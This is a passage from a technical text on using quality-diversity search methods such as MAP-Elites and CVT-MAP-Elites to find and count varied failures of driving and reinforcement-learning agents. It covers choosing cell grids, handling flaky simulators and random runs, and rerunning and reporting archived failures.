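MAP-Elites' coverage rose on the finer grid in the first of these studies, but its QD-score fell on finer grids in the second. *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance* (2018), a study of walking robots, found that a 5-by-5 map gave better results on average than a 7-by-7 or 9-by-9 map, although the 5-by-5 map's coverage was especially poor on one robot. The size of the mutations mattered more than the size of the map. The best resolution therefore depends on the search method and the task, so a tester can't look it up.

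Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment for a search for failures. Mazouni et al. and Zohdinasab et al. changed the pair of axes but not the number of intervals. A tester who has saved every run can recount the failures at any resolution without running more simulations, but would have to repeat the search at each cell size to learn how the size affects which failures it finds.

### Grids that change

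A uniform grid, with intervals of equal width, is the easiest to read, and its cells stay the same from one search to the next. Its weakness is that a border can separate failures with nearly the same value. With a cut at 0.2, failures at 0.199 and 0.201 count as distinct, while failures at 0.201 and 0.299 may count as the same. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) raises the related objection that assigning each candidate to one cell may not capture that the space is continuous.

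Some searches start with a coarse grid and refine it. Mouret and Clune ran their neural-network search for 10,000 rounds of 2,000 candidates. The grid began at 64 by 64 cells and doubled the number of intervals per axis after 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 rounds, ending at 512 by 512. Large cells make candidates compete early on, and small cells keep more detail later. In failure testing, a grid refined this way would separate only the failures found after each change, because when two failures fall in the same coarse cell, the search discards the milder one.

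The same limit applies to changing the grid after the run, as DeepHyperion does when it places the tests of several tools on one shared grid. A tester can always merge cells of a finished archive, but can split them only by using runs that the archive discarded. Saving the measured values of every run, not just the cell numbers, removes this problem.

Other grids adapt to the tests they receive. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) describes two methods that do this. MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries periodically moves the cell boundaries to follow the distribution of the candidates and increases the resolution over time. Cluster-Elites moves the cell centers to raise coverage.

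Placing the cuts closer together where results are crowded suits a search for good designs, but it can mislead a tester. Suppose 90 of 100 crashes come from late braking at 13 to 15 meters per second, and the other ten have various causes and happen at lower speeds. If the program sets five speed intervals so that each holds 20 crashes, it spreads the late-braking failure across all five and puts the ten slower crashes, despite their different causes, in a single interval with ten late-braking ones.

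A hierarchical grid divides a cell into smaller ones only where that is useful. Cully and Demiris mention hierarchical partitioning as one way to keep the number of cells independent of the number of axes. A tester could replay several runs from a cell and divide it only if the failures have different causes. The extra cells would then reflect differences that someone has checked. To compare two tools, the tester would need to finish dividing the cells before counting both tools' failures on the final grid.

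### A fixed number of cells for any number of axes

A grid with only two intervals per axis has about a million cells at 20 axes. At 50 axes, a computer would need 4,096 terabytes of memory just to list the cells, according to *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016). Researchers usually respond by using fewer intervals per axis as they add axes. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (Flageat, Allard and colleagues, 2022) uses 30 intervals per axis for most robots whose grids have one or two axes, but only five for robots whose grids have four or six.

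The alternative from Vassiliades and colleagues, CVT-MAP-Elites, lets the tester choose the total number of cells, k, and works out their positions before the search:

1. The program places k centers at random in the space of descriptors.
2. It draws a much larger number of random sample points.
3. It assigns every sample point to the nearest center.
4. It moves each center to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the centers have spread out.

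Each cell then consists of all the points closer to its center than to any other. Mathematicians call this division a centroidal Voronoi tessellation. Each test goes to the cell with the nearest center, and the rest of the search works as in MAP-Elites.

Vassiliades and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach the middle of a maze. The descriptor was the robot's position at 1, 5, 10, 25, 125 or 500 moments, so it had between 2 and 1,000 axes. Each search ran 200,000 tests, and the Voronoi version always had 5,000 cells. The table shows the median share of cells filled over 30 searches.

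| Axes | Grid cells | Grid: share filled | Voronoi: share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | too many to store | not possible | 38% |
| 1,000 | too many to store | not possible | 36% |

The share of grid cells filled fell sharply because the total number of cells grew. The grid searches filled about 5,000 cells each at 10 and 20 axes, compared with about 3,600 at two axes. The robot also reached its goal about equally well with both methods. In the maze, the main advantage of Voronoi cells was that the program could still run with 50 or more axes.

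A second task, finding fast gaits for a six-legged robot, showed a real difference in quality. The descriptor was either the share of time each leg touched the ground (6 axes) or some of the controller's settings (12, 24 or 36 axes). The Voronoi version had 10,000 cells. The table gives the median speed of the best gait, in meters per second.

| Axes | Grid cells | Grid | Voronoi |
|---|---|---|---|
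| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 36 | too many to store | not possible | 0.44 |

Vassiliades and colleagues attribute the grid's decline to weaker competition. With hundreds of thousands of elites, a slow gait is as likely to become a parent as a fast one. In testing, the equivalent would be a search that keeps mutating harmless scenarios.

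They also varied the number of Voronoi cells on the six-axis version. For the intact robot, archives with 10 to 10,000 cells reached similar best speeds, and 100,000 cells gave clearly lower ones. When they removed one leg and retested the same archives, 10,000 cells gave the best result and 10 cells the worst. A small archive was enough to find one fast gait, but handling situations not seen in training took a more varied one. Finding failures with different causes seems closer to the second case.

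CVT-MAP-Elites uses a fixed number of Voronoi cells, so adding axes does not raise the maximum number of distinct failures, but it makes each cell cover a wider range of every axis. If 5,000 equal cells were cubes, each would span 1.4% of every axis on a two-axis map, 43% with 10 axes and 65% with 20. At 20 axes, two failures would usually have to differ on several axes to land in different cells. CVT-MAP-Elites therefore avoids splitting similar failures across many cells, as a fine grid does, but with many axes it merges different failures into one cell.

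The centers also have to lie where runs can go. The maze robot moves at most two units per step, so Vassiliades and colleagues drew sample routes within this limit. If they had drawn each position independently, most centers would have been routes that require the robot to jump across the maze. A tester who can't write down such limits could use recordings from a few thousand random runs as the sample points, but the cells would then be concentrated where random runs are most common.

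There is little reason to switch to CVT-MAP-Elites on maps with only two axes. When Flageat and colleagues compared it with grid-based MAP-Elites on a four-legged robot, the two methods filled their maps about equally well, and CVT-MAP-Elites needed slightly more computing time to find the nearest cell center.

### Distance in place of cells

An archive can also use a distance rule like AURORA's instead of cells. Under this rule, a test has to compete only if it lies within a set distance l of one already in the archive. The rule suits learned axes because nobody knows their range in advance.

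Under an early version of this rule, high-quality candidates from the middle of the map, where they were easier to find, gradually replaced the more unusual ones at the edge. In a failure archive, another severe failure of a familiar kind would replace a rare but mild one at the edge.

The version by Cully and Demiris prevents this in two ways. The new test can replace its nearest neighbor only if it is farther than l from the second-nearest test. It must also improve the archive on balance, taking into account both its quality Q and its novelty N, the average distance to its nearest neighbors. For a new test 1 and an old test 2, the conditions are

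N₁ ≥ (1 − ε)N₂, Q₁ ≥ (1 − ε)Q₂, and (N₁ − N₂)Q₂ > −(Q₁ − Q₂)N₂

where ε is the largest loss that the tester accepts on either measure. With ε at 0.1, a test that is 8% more severe and 5% less novel gets in. One that is 5% more severe and 8% less novel does not.

The distance l plays the part of the cell size. Janmohamed and Cully explain that if l is too large, few tests can enter and the search struggles to explore, while if it is too small, poor tests enter without competing. With two axes, halving l makes room for roughly four times as many failures in the same region. Some programs adjust l during the search to keep the archive near a target size:

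l ← l × (1 + c × (archive size − target size))

Here c is a small constant. If c is 0.0001 and the target is 1,000 tests, the program raises l by 5% when the archive holds 1,500. This keeps the archive near 1,000 tests whatever the agent does, so the archive's size does not indicate how many ways the agent can fail.

A distance rule avoids the problem of two near-identical failures falling on either side of a cut, but its result depends on the order in which tests arrive. Suppose three failures lie at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 on a single axis, with l at 0.1. If the outer two arrive first, the archive keeps both and rejects the middle one because it is too close to each. If the middle one arrives first and is the most severe, the archive will usually keep only that one. Testers who want a reproducible count can save all the failures and apply the rule afterward in a fixed order, for example from most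 to least severe.

### Searching with many axes

More axes make it harder for a search to find a direction that leads to something new. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with CMA-MAE on the benchmark that sends most candidates to the center of the map. The archive had 10,000 cells however many axes it had, and each round produced 540 candidates. With ten axes, the candidates eventually landed in only about 30 cells per round. All candidates in a cell face the same threshold, so if they are also equally good, they get identical scores, which give the optimizer no direction to follow.

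Discount model search replaces the separate threshold for each cell with a neural network that predicts a threshold for every point in the space. Two candidates in the same cell can then receive different scores, and the higher score indicates the direction of less explored regions. After each round, the program trains the network on the new candidates and on the centers of some empty cells. Without the empty cells, the network gave arbitrary high thresholds to regions that the search had never visited.

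The table gives the average coverage over 20 searches.

| Axes | MAP-Elites | CMA-MAE | Discount model search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.8% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 35.6% | 9.1% | 96.0% |
| 50 | 40.9% | 24.2% | 87.0% |

The new method did better at every size, but this was on a formula designed to cause crowding, and its advantage was smaller or absent on some other tasks. The method also doesn't change the archive's cells, so with 50 axes and 10,000 cells, each cell still groups very different candidates together, however well the search fills the archive.

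Tjanaka and colleagues also let users define cells by example. The user supplies a set of images, each image becomes the center of a cell, and a candidate goes into the cell whose image it most resembles. A tester could do the same with records of real accidents, so that each cell holds the simulated failures most like one known accident. The grouping would depend on how the tester measures resemblance, and a simulated failure unlike any recorded accident would still go into one of the cells.

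Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the cells from the score itself. They treat each candidate as a lamp that lights up the map around it, more brightly if its quality is higher. The brightness at a point b is

v(b) = max over n of fₙ × exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

where fₙ is the quality of candidate n, bₙ is its descriptor, and σ sets how far the light reaches. The Soft QD Score is the total brightness over the map. As σ shrinks toward zero, the score becomes proportional to the ordinary QD-score on a very fine grid.

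Testers can turn this score into a count of failures without drawing cell borders by giving every failure a quality of 1 and dividing the score by (2πσ²)^(d/2), where d is the number of axes. Away from the edges of the map, one failure then counts as 1, and two identical failures together also count as 1. Two failures count as about 1.4 if they are σ apart, about 1.7 at 2σ, and almost 2 when they are far apart. The count still depends on σ, just as a grid's count depends on the width of its cells.

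To search with the score, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis use an approximation that is easier to compute:

Σ fₙ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²), with the second sum over all pairs

The first sum rewards quality, and the second pushes similar candidates apart. The constant γ² equals 8σ². This approximation should not be used for counting. Three identical failures of quality 1 would score 3 − 3 = 0, because the approximation subtracts the overlap of each pair but never adds back what all three share. The error shrinks as candidates spread out.

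On a benchmark with 4, 8 and 16 axes, two searches with 10,000 cells did slightly better than the soft method at 4 axes, and the soft method did better at 8 and 16. In a five-axis task of arranging colored circles to match a picture, the soft method covered slightly fewer cells than its closest rival (5.68% against 5.85%) but scored higher on an estimate of the number of distinct clusters (5.49 against 3.93). Hedayatian and Nikolaidis explain that the rival had filled a smaller region more densely, much as tool A did in the invented comparison.

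Few testers can use the search as it stands, because it needs to know how a tiny change in the candidate would change its quality and descriptor, and most simulators can't provide that information. The score doesn't need it, so testers can compute the score for failures that any tool has found.

### A procedure for choosing the cells

The test budget should be set first, because it limits the number of axes and how finely each can be divided. If a tester wants an average of m tests per cell from n tests on d axes, each axis can have about (n/m)^(1/d) intervals. With 5,000 tests and ten per cell, that allows 22 intervals on two axes, 7 on three, 4 on four and 2 on six. No experiment supports ten as the right average for failure testing, but with ten, even if half the tests fall into a few cells, the other cells still average about five competing tests. If the budget allows only two or three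 intervals per axis, several two-axis maps are usually more useful than one map with all the axes.

The tester's second decision is how small a difference matters for repair. The tester can show an engineer pairs of failures that are increasingly far apart on one axis and ask when the repair would change. If a car that brakes late at 12 meters per second needs the same repair as one that brakes late at 15, an interval of 1 meter per second would split one failure across several cells. Cells should be at least as wide as the difference that changes the repair, and wider than the variation between repeated runs of the same test. If the budget only allows cells wider than the engineer asks for, the tester should expect some cells to combine distinct failures and should replay several runs from each cell.

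In the third step, after the search, the tester uses the saved values to count the failure cells on a grid with half as many intervals per axis as the chosen one, on the chosen grid, and on a grid with twice as many. The tester reports all three counts with the total number of failing tests. Suppose 400 failing tests fill 9, 11 and 12 cells. They probably form about ten separate groups, although a group may still contain several causes. If they fill 12, 45 and 160 cells, they cover a continuous region, and none of the three counts is the number of separate faults. As the count approaches 400, it measures only the number of failing tests.

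A measure of spread helps to interpret these counts. For each cell with a failure, Zohdinasab and colleagues count the steps along the grid to the farthest other cell with a failure, then average the results. The average was 10.14 steps for the car's lane position and steering variation. The tester should divide the average by the number of intervals per axis, since doubling the intervals would otherwise roughly double it. One isolated failure can raise the average considerably, so the tester should use it only as a supplement to the counts.

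To compare tools, the tester needs the same axes, ranges and cuts for all of them, and should fix these before any tool runs. If the ranges come from the most extreme values observed, adding a tool can change the counts of all the others. Tools that find very different numbers of failures should also be compared on equal numbers of failures. For example, the tester can draw 60 of tool A's 300 failures at random, count the cells they fill, repeat this a few hundred times and average the counts. On the grid with 100 intervals per axis, tool A would fill about 45 cells with 60 failures, compared with 95 for all 300 and 60 for tool B.

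## Keeping the archive right when runs are random

With many agents and simulators, the same test can land in different places on the map from run to run, but the counts in the last section assume that its place is fixed. In two runs of the same road, the car may leave it at 9 meters per second and then at 11, which puts the road in two different cells of Map 2. On a third run, the car may stay on the road. MAP-Elites runs each scenario once, so its archive holds whichever result that run produced.

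Mazouni and colleagues ruled this out in their Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Taxi experiments by fixing all the randomness, so that each test had only one possible run. Testers usually fix randomness with a seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. A fixed seed makes a failure repeatable, but the failure may occur with almost no other seed.

### Where the randomness comes from

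Randomness enters a test in four places, and each calls for different treatment:

- **Simulator timing.** A driving simulator computes physics, draws camera images and exchanges messages with the driving program at the same time. Small differences in timing change what the program receives. This variation belongs to the test equipment, so testers should remove as much of it as they can.
- **Random environments.** Other drivers, wind or the starting position may vary by design. The agent will meet this variation in use, so it belongs in the test.
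- **Random agents.** A language model usually picks each word by chance from several likely ones, and some trained agents pick their actions the same way. This also belongs in the test if the agent will run that way in use.
- **Noisy labels.** A labeling model may file one prompt under "slang" and then, asked again, under "misspelled". The agent's run has not changed.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) similarly separates randomness in the algorithm from variability in the infrastructure that runs it. To measure each source, a tester can take 20 scenarios, fix every seed and run each scenario ten times. Any remaining variation comes from the simulator. The tester then randomizes the agent's choices, then the environment, and records how much the results vary at each stage.

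Labels take the least compute to check, because the tester can relabel a saved run without simulating anything. If a model picks the right category 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five labels is right at least 94% of the time. Repeated labeling does not help when the model misunderstands a category the same way every time.

On an input axis, only a test's verdict and severity can change between runs. On an outcome axis, the cell can change too.

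### How much driving simulators vary

Fixing the seeds does not always make a simulator repeatable. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random scenarios for five combinations of simulator and driving program and ran each ten times. They used 1,000 scenarios per combination, except with Transfuser, where each run took 12 minutes and they used 100. They fixed the seeds, traffic lights and types of other cars wherever the simulator allowed it.

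A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others even though nothing has changed. The table shows the share of flaky tests for each of four requirements.

| Simulator and driving program | Stay in lane | Keep clear of other cars | Keep clear of fixed objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
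| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver alone on a one-lane road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The last two rows use the same simulator and the same driver, so the traffic and the richer surroundings probably account for most of the difference in lane keeping. Pylot and Transfuser also share a simulator, but Transfuser steers with one neural network, while Pylot combines several networks with a conventional controller. Amini and colleagues think Pylot's controller corrects small errors before they reach the wheels.

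The BeamNG rates are probably too high. Amini and colleagues also counted the random tests that failed at least once in ten runs, and the four counts were identical to the numbers of flaky tests, which would mean that no test failed all ten runs. In that case, a single run should catch at most 90% of these tests on average, but for fixed objects it caught 325 of 328. The counts for CARLA's built-in driver also conflict with its rates. Ten runs per test found 645 tests in which the car came too close to another. Only about 66 of these should be flaky, so single runs should have found most of them, but they found none. Pylot's counts are consistent. Single runs found 19 tests in which it came too close to another car, and ten runs per test found 66.

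Rates elsewhere vary just as much. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in another simulator, MetaDrive. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. Testers therefore have to measure the rate on their own setup.

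The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. Amini and colleagues argue against discarding flaky tests, after watching ten runs each of 40 such tests from the two CARLA setups with the built-in driver and Pylot. Only one test had a run that broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, every run was plausible and the runs differed only slightly, but sometimes enough to decide whether the car hit another vehicle.

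Testers can also repeat a scenario in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes an earlier framework, digital siblings, that runs a separate search in each of two simulators and produces a map from each. Tests that give the same result in both simulators should be less flaky. When the results differ, the tester still has to find out which simulator is closer to a real road.

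### Tests in the wrong cell

Suppose that the value of an axis varies from run to run along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a test's true value, its average over many runs, is equally likely to lie anywhere in a cell of width w. With k = w/σ, the chance that a single run files the test in its true cell is

P = 2Φ(k) − 1 − (2/k) × (φ(0) − φ(k))

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k, and φ(k) is the curve's height at k. If σ is half a cell width, k is 2 and P is 0.954 − 0.345, or about 61%. With two axes that vary independently, both must be right, which happens 37% of the time.

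Averaging n runs divides σ by √n.

| Runs averaged per test | Right cell, one axis | Right cell, two axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% |
| 64 | 95% | 90% |

When σ is at most half the cell width w, P is close to 1 − 0.8σ/w. P depends only on the ratio of noise to cell width, so doubling the width of the cells raises P as much as running every test four times and averaging the results. Wider cells need no extra runs, but they lower the archive's resolution. Neither remedy helps a test whose true value lies on a border between cells, because its measured value falls on each side half of the time, however many runs the tester averages.

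Misfiled tests inflate coverage, as wrong labels do. Even if no scenario reaches a cell on average, an unusual run of a scenario from a neighboring cell can fill it. That test stays until a more severe one lands in the cell, and any replacement will also be misfiled.

Averaging doesn't work when a scenario has two typical outcomes. If a car leaves the road at 6 meters per second in half of its runs and at 14 in the other half, its average is 10, a speed at which it never left the road. The tester should file such a scenario in the cell where most of its runs land, or list it under both.

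### Lucky failures

Suppose ten scenarios fall in one cell, each of them fails in 10% of runs, and the search runs each one once. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The archive then shows a failure in this cell, but the scenario it keeps will fail again only one time in ten. On a map with 100 such cells, the search would report failures in about 65, and rerunning each elite once would confirm six or seven of them.

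Recorded severity is biased in the same way. If 100 equally severe tests land in a cell and their severity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, the highest result is on average 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.25 meters, above the true value. A scenario that is truly a meter worse than the rest but had an ordinary run loses its place to that result. The exaggeration grows as a cell receives more tests, so a longer search doesn't correct it.

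A failure that happens in only some runs may still matter. If the variation comes from other drivers or from the agent's own choices, a situation that ends in a crash one time in ten is dangerous. But it is a mistake to record that situation as though it always failed and let it replace one that fails every time.

### Running every test several times

The simplest remedy is to run each new test n times and average the results, as Q-DEG did with four runs per scene. However, this means searching fewer scenarios. With a budget of 5,000 runs, running each test 16 times allows only 312 scenarios.

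Running each scenario a few times only modestly reduces the chance that a lucky failure enters the archive. Suppose the archive accepts only scenarios that fail in at least half of their runs. For the ten scenarios above, the chance that at least one gets in is 65% with one run each, 42% with four and less than 2% with ten.

Testers can avoid most of the extra runs by repeating only the scenarios that fail the first time. About one of the ten scenarios will fail at first, and running it nine more times brings the total to about 19 runs instead of 100. But a scenario that fails half the time has an even chance of being dropped after its first run.

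Amini and colleagues trained a program to decide which tests to repeat. It predicts from a test's settings and the first run's scores whether the scores will vary. The tester repeats the test as long as the program predicts variation, up to ten runs. For 1,000 tests, this took 4,420 runs with CARLA's built-in driver, 3,631 with Pylot and 4,396 with BeamNG, instead of 10,000 each. The worst failures found this way were more severe than those from single runs, but less severe than those from running every test ten times.

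A simple rule, which repeated a test as long as its scores differed by more than a set margin, took 5,323, 7,391 and 4,153 runs. Pylot was therefore the only one of the three for which the trained program needed far fewer runs. The program also needed 10,000 runs for its training data, ten for each of 1,000 tests. For Pylot, it saved about 6,400 runs per 1,000 tests compared with running every test ten times, so it would make up for the training runs after about 1,600 tests.

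All of these searches recorded the worst run of each test. This is a good way to learn whether a scenario can fail, but it doesn't measure how often it fails, and it makes chance failures more common in the archive.

### Adaptive sampling

Adaptive sampling spends the extra runs where two tests compete for a cell. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, built it into MAP-Elites. In a search for failures it would work as follows:

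1. The program runs a new test once and looks up the cell for its average descriptor. If the cell is empty, the test takes it.
2. If the cell has an elite and the new test is less severe on average, the program runs the elite once more. It discards the new test if more than half of that test's visits were to this cell.
3. If the new test is more severe, the program keeps running it until it has as many runs as the elite. If it is still ahead, it takes the cell.
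4. If the extra runs move an elite's average descriptor into another cell, the elite leaves and competes there. The program stores up to ten tests per cell, so the next most severe one can take the vacant place.

An elite gets another run each time it beats a challenger, so its recorded failure rate tends to move toward its true rate. For example, a scenario that fails 10% of the time but entered the archive after failing its only run will have a recorded failure rate of 19%, on average, after nine more runs.

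Adaptive sampling never reruns an elite that has no challengers. Failure archives often receive only a few tests per cell, so many elites could go unchallenged. With an average of two tests per cell, as in the Lunar Lander search, many elites would keep their cells after a single run. Testers who use adaptive sampling should therefore also rerun each test that enters an empty cell.

Justesen and colleagues compared their adaptive sampling method with averaging over 1, 10 and 100 runs. On a standard benchmark formula with noise in the score only, adaptive sampling gave the best total quality. When they added noise to the descriptor, the archives built with fixed numbers of runs got worse as the search went on, because unstable candidates accumulated in them. In the two-legged walking task, averaging ten runs did best and adaptive sampling came second, but they ran that comparison only once,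 so those two could easily swap places.

Step 4 is essential. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, found that adaptive sampling without this step did worse than plain MAP-Elites when the descriptor was noisy. An elite with a high true score could sit in the wrong cell, and extra runs only confirmed its score, so no candidate that belonged there could replace it.

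### Several tests in each cell

Flageat and Cully's method, Deep-Grid MAP-Elites, runs each candidate only once and keeps up to 50 candidates in each cell instead of one. The program picks a cell at random, then a candidate from that cell, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. It runs a mutated copy of that candidate and adds the copy to the cell that matches its behavior in that run. If that cell is full, the copy replaces a randomly chosen occupant, regardless of score.

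The method relies on copies being similar to their parents. Copies of a correctly filed candidate tend to land in the same cell, so its relatives gradually take over that cell, while copies of a misfiled candidate tend to land elsewhere, and a new arrival eventually replaces the original. In a full cell of 50, a given candidate has a 36% chance of surviving 50 arrivals and about a 2% chance of surviving 200.

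Flageat and Cully tested this on the benchmark function, a simulated arm with eight joints and a six-legged robot, with noise in both score and descriptor. They drew from each cell 50 times and checked whether the average descriptor belonged there. With plain MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% of the elites were in the right cell. If the noise had a standard deviation of one cell width, as their settings suggest, the formula above gives 14% for a single run on two axes. With Deep-Grid, about 80% of the cells were right, and corrected coverage and total quality were the best on all three tasks. Adaptive sampling with moving elites and fixed averages over 50 runs came next, with similar results, though adaptive sampling reached them sooner.

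The 80% describes the average of a cell's 50 occupants, which is a more lenient test than checking whether one stored scenario stays in its cell. The searches also used 20 million runs for each of the first two tasks and 5 million for the third, on grids of about 10,000 cells, or 500 to 2,000 runs per cell. With 50 places per cell, a tester with 5,000 runs could fill only 4% of the places on a grid of 2,500 cells.

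The random replacement is also as likely to discard a rare, severe failure as a harmless run, so testers who use the method should save every run and choose each cell's representative after the search.

The noise in these experiments had the same size everywhere, which is seldom true of agents. For example, a car about to lose its grip varies far more between runs than one on a straight road. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) presents eight small tasks with a simulated arm, designed to expose such weaknesses. The tasks differ in where the uncertainty enters, its distribution and its size.

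### Corrected archives

A tester can also leave the search alone and check its archive at the end. In their benchmark of walking robots, Flageat and colleagues did this in three steps. They ran every stored controller 50 more times, averaged its score and descriptor, and placed it in a new, empty archive under the usual rules. Controllers that turned out to belong in the same cell had to compete again. They measured the damage as

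coverage loss = (coverage − corrected coverage) / coverage

and did the same for the QD-score. For a four-legged robot, both losses reached 80% with MAP-Elites and with CVT-MAP-Elites. Four out of five filled cells were therefore empty after the correction. Random search had filled far fewer cells but lost a smaller share of them, because it has no mechanism that favors candidates with a lucky run.

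These figures come from searches for good controllers, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for failure archives. The bias works the same way whether the search keeps the best run or the worst, so a tester whose agent or simulator is random should expect some loss and measure it.

Flageat and colleagues did not count the reruns toward the search budget, but a tester has to budget for them. Rerunning 200 elites 50 times each takes 10,000 runs, twice the budget of the Lunar Lander search. Correcting the archive also empties some cells. Real failures may have been discarded from those cells because a lucky elite scored higher, so it is worth rerunning the runners-up there if the tester saved them.

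### Severe or reliable

Even after correcting an archive, testers must decide which of two accurately measured failures to keep. Suppose scenario A sends the car 0.5 meters off the road in every run, while scenario B sends it 4 meters off in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. Ranking by average severity keeps A, because B's average is 0.4 meters, while ranking by the worst run keeps B.

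Robot designers face the same choice. In *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) compare a robot that reliably walks at 90% of its top speed with one that walks faster but falls more often, and point out that neither is better in itself. Two of their methods need the user's preference before the search, and one lets the user choose afterward. Their methods did better than earlier methods for random tasks, which they take as a sign that keeping reproducible candidates gives the search useful stepping stones.

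*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) gathers the existing methods for random tasks into one scheme and adds a new one, EME, as a sensible first choice. It focuses on estimating a candidate's true performance and leaves a detailed study of reproducibility to later work.

Reproducible failures are useful to testers because an engineer can replay them and tell whether a repair has fixed them. With scenario B, ten clean runs after a repair are weak evidence, because an unrepaired car would also pass all ten about 35% of the time. But a tester who keeps only reproducible failures will lose the rare and severe ones, so it is safer to keep one archive for each ranking, and both archives can use the same runs.

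### Making an axis out of the randomness

Testers who repeat runs to steady a descriptor can also use those runs to define one. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extend the earlier Lunar Lander work to tests with random executions, and use those executions to define a general descriptor that needs no knowledge of the task. They compared two quality-diversity searches with an existing testing tool in three environments, and examined how the results depend on the descriptor and the number of runs per test. The quality-diversity searches found more varied failures without finding significantly fewer of them. A general descriptor is therefore a reasonable starting point for a task with no obvious axes, though the result doesn't show that it separates causes better than one an engineer would design.

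If the agent or the environment is random, a tester can run one agent repeatedly and measure how much its runs vary, much as Betten and colleagues did across 15 agents. The failure rate or the spread of final positions could then serve as an axis. Suppose a car hits the same spot on a barrier in every run of one scenario, but in another it hits the left barrier, the right barrier or nothing, depending on small differences at the start. The average final position could put both scenarios in one cell, but an axis for spread would separate them. An engineer would look for a wrong rule in the first scenario and an unstable controller in the second.

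Such an axis is useful only if the variation comes from the agent or from conditions it will meet in use. If the variation comes from simulator timing, the axis sorts scenarios by how much they disturb that timing. The spread must also add information beyond severity. If severity is the failure rate p, for example, the standard deviation of the pass/fail verdict is √(p(1 − p)), which severity already determines.

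The number of runs limits how finely a tester can divide the axis. For a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from n runs is typically off by about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% for 5 runs, 24% for 10 and 10% for 50. With five or ten runs per test, a tester can justify at most two or three intervals. The tester should also give every test the same number of runs if the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest value, as in Amini and colleagues, because that difference is on average 2.7 times as large for ten runs as for two.

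### Reporting archived failures

Before reporting an archive, the tester should rerun its failures and publish the results with them:

1. Save the scenario, the seed, and the versions of the agent and simulator for every run.
2. Rerun each archived failure 20 times with new seeds. Leave the original run out of the count, because the scenario is in the archive precisely because that run failed.
3. Report the number of reruns, the number that failed, and a 95% interval for the failure rate.
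4. Report how many of the failing reruns landed in the original cell.
5. Move each failure to the cell where most of its failing reruns landed, let the tests there compete again, and report the number of failure cells before and after.

For step 3, the Wilson interval works well even when all or none of the reruns fail:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of reruns that failed, n is the number of reruns, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to three invented failures.

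| Failure | Failed reruns | 95% interval for the failure rate | Failing reruns in the original cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | 19 of 20 |
| G2 | 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% | 4 of 10 |
| G3 | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 2 of 2 |

G1 is ready for an engineer. G2 is a real failure, but its cell describes fewer than half of its crashes, so the tester should check which cells the others fell in and may need to list it under two kinds of failure. G3 fails rarely, and two failing runs are too few to say whether it belongs in its cell. The tester should replay both to check whether the simulator caused the failures before attributing them to the agent.

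If 20 reruns for every failure are too many, the tester can start with five and continue only where the results are mixed. A scenario that passes all five may still fail sometimes. The chance of five passes is 3% if it fails half of the time, but 59% if it fails 10% of the time. The tester should therefore list a scenario that passes all five as "not reproduced in five reruns" and keep it in the log.

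## Finding the failures that the axes hide

Reruns show whether the failures in an archive are real and are in the right cells, but they can't recover a failure the archive never kept. Hand-made axes separate failures only by differences the tester thought of before the search began.

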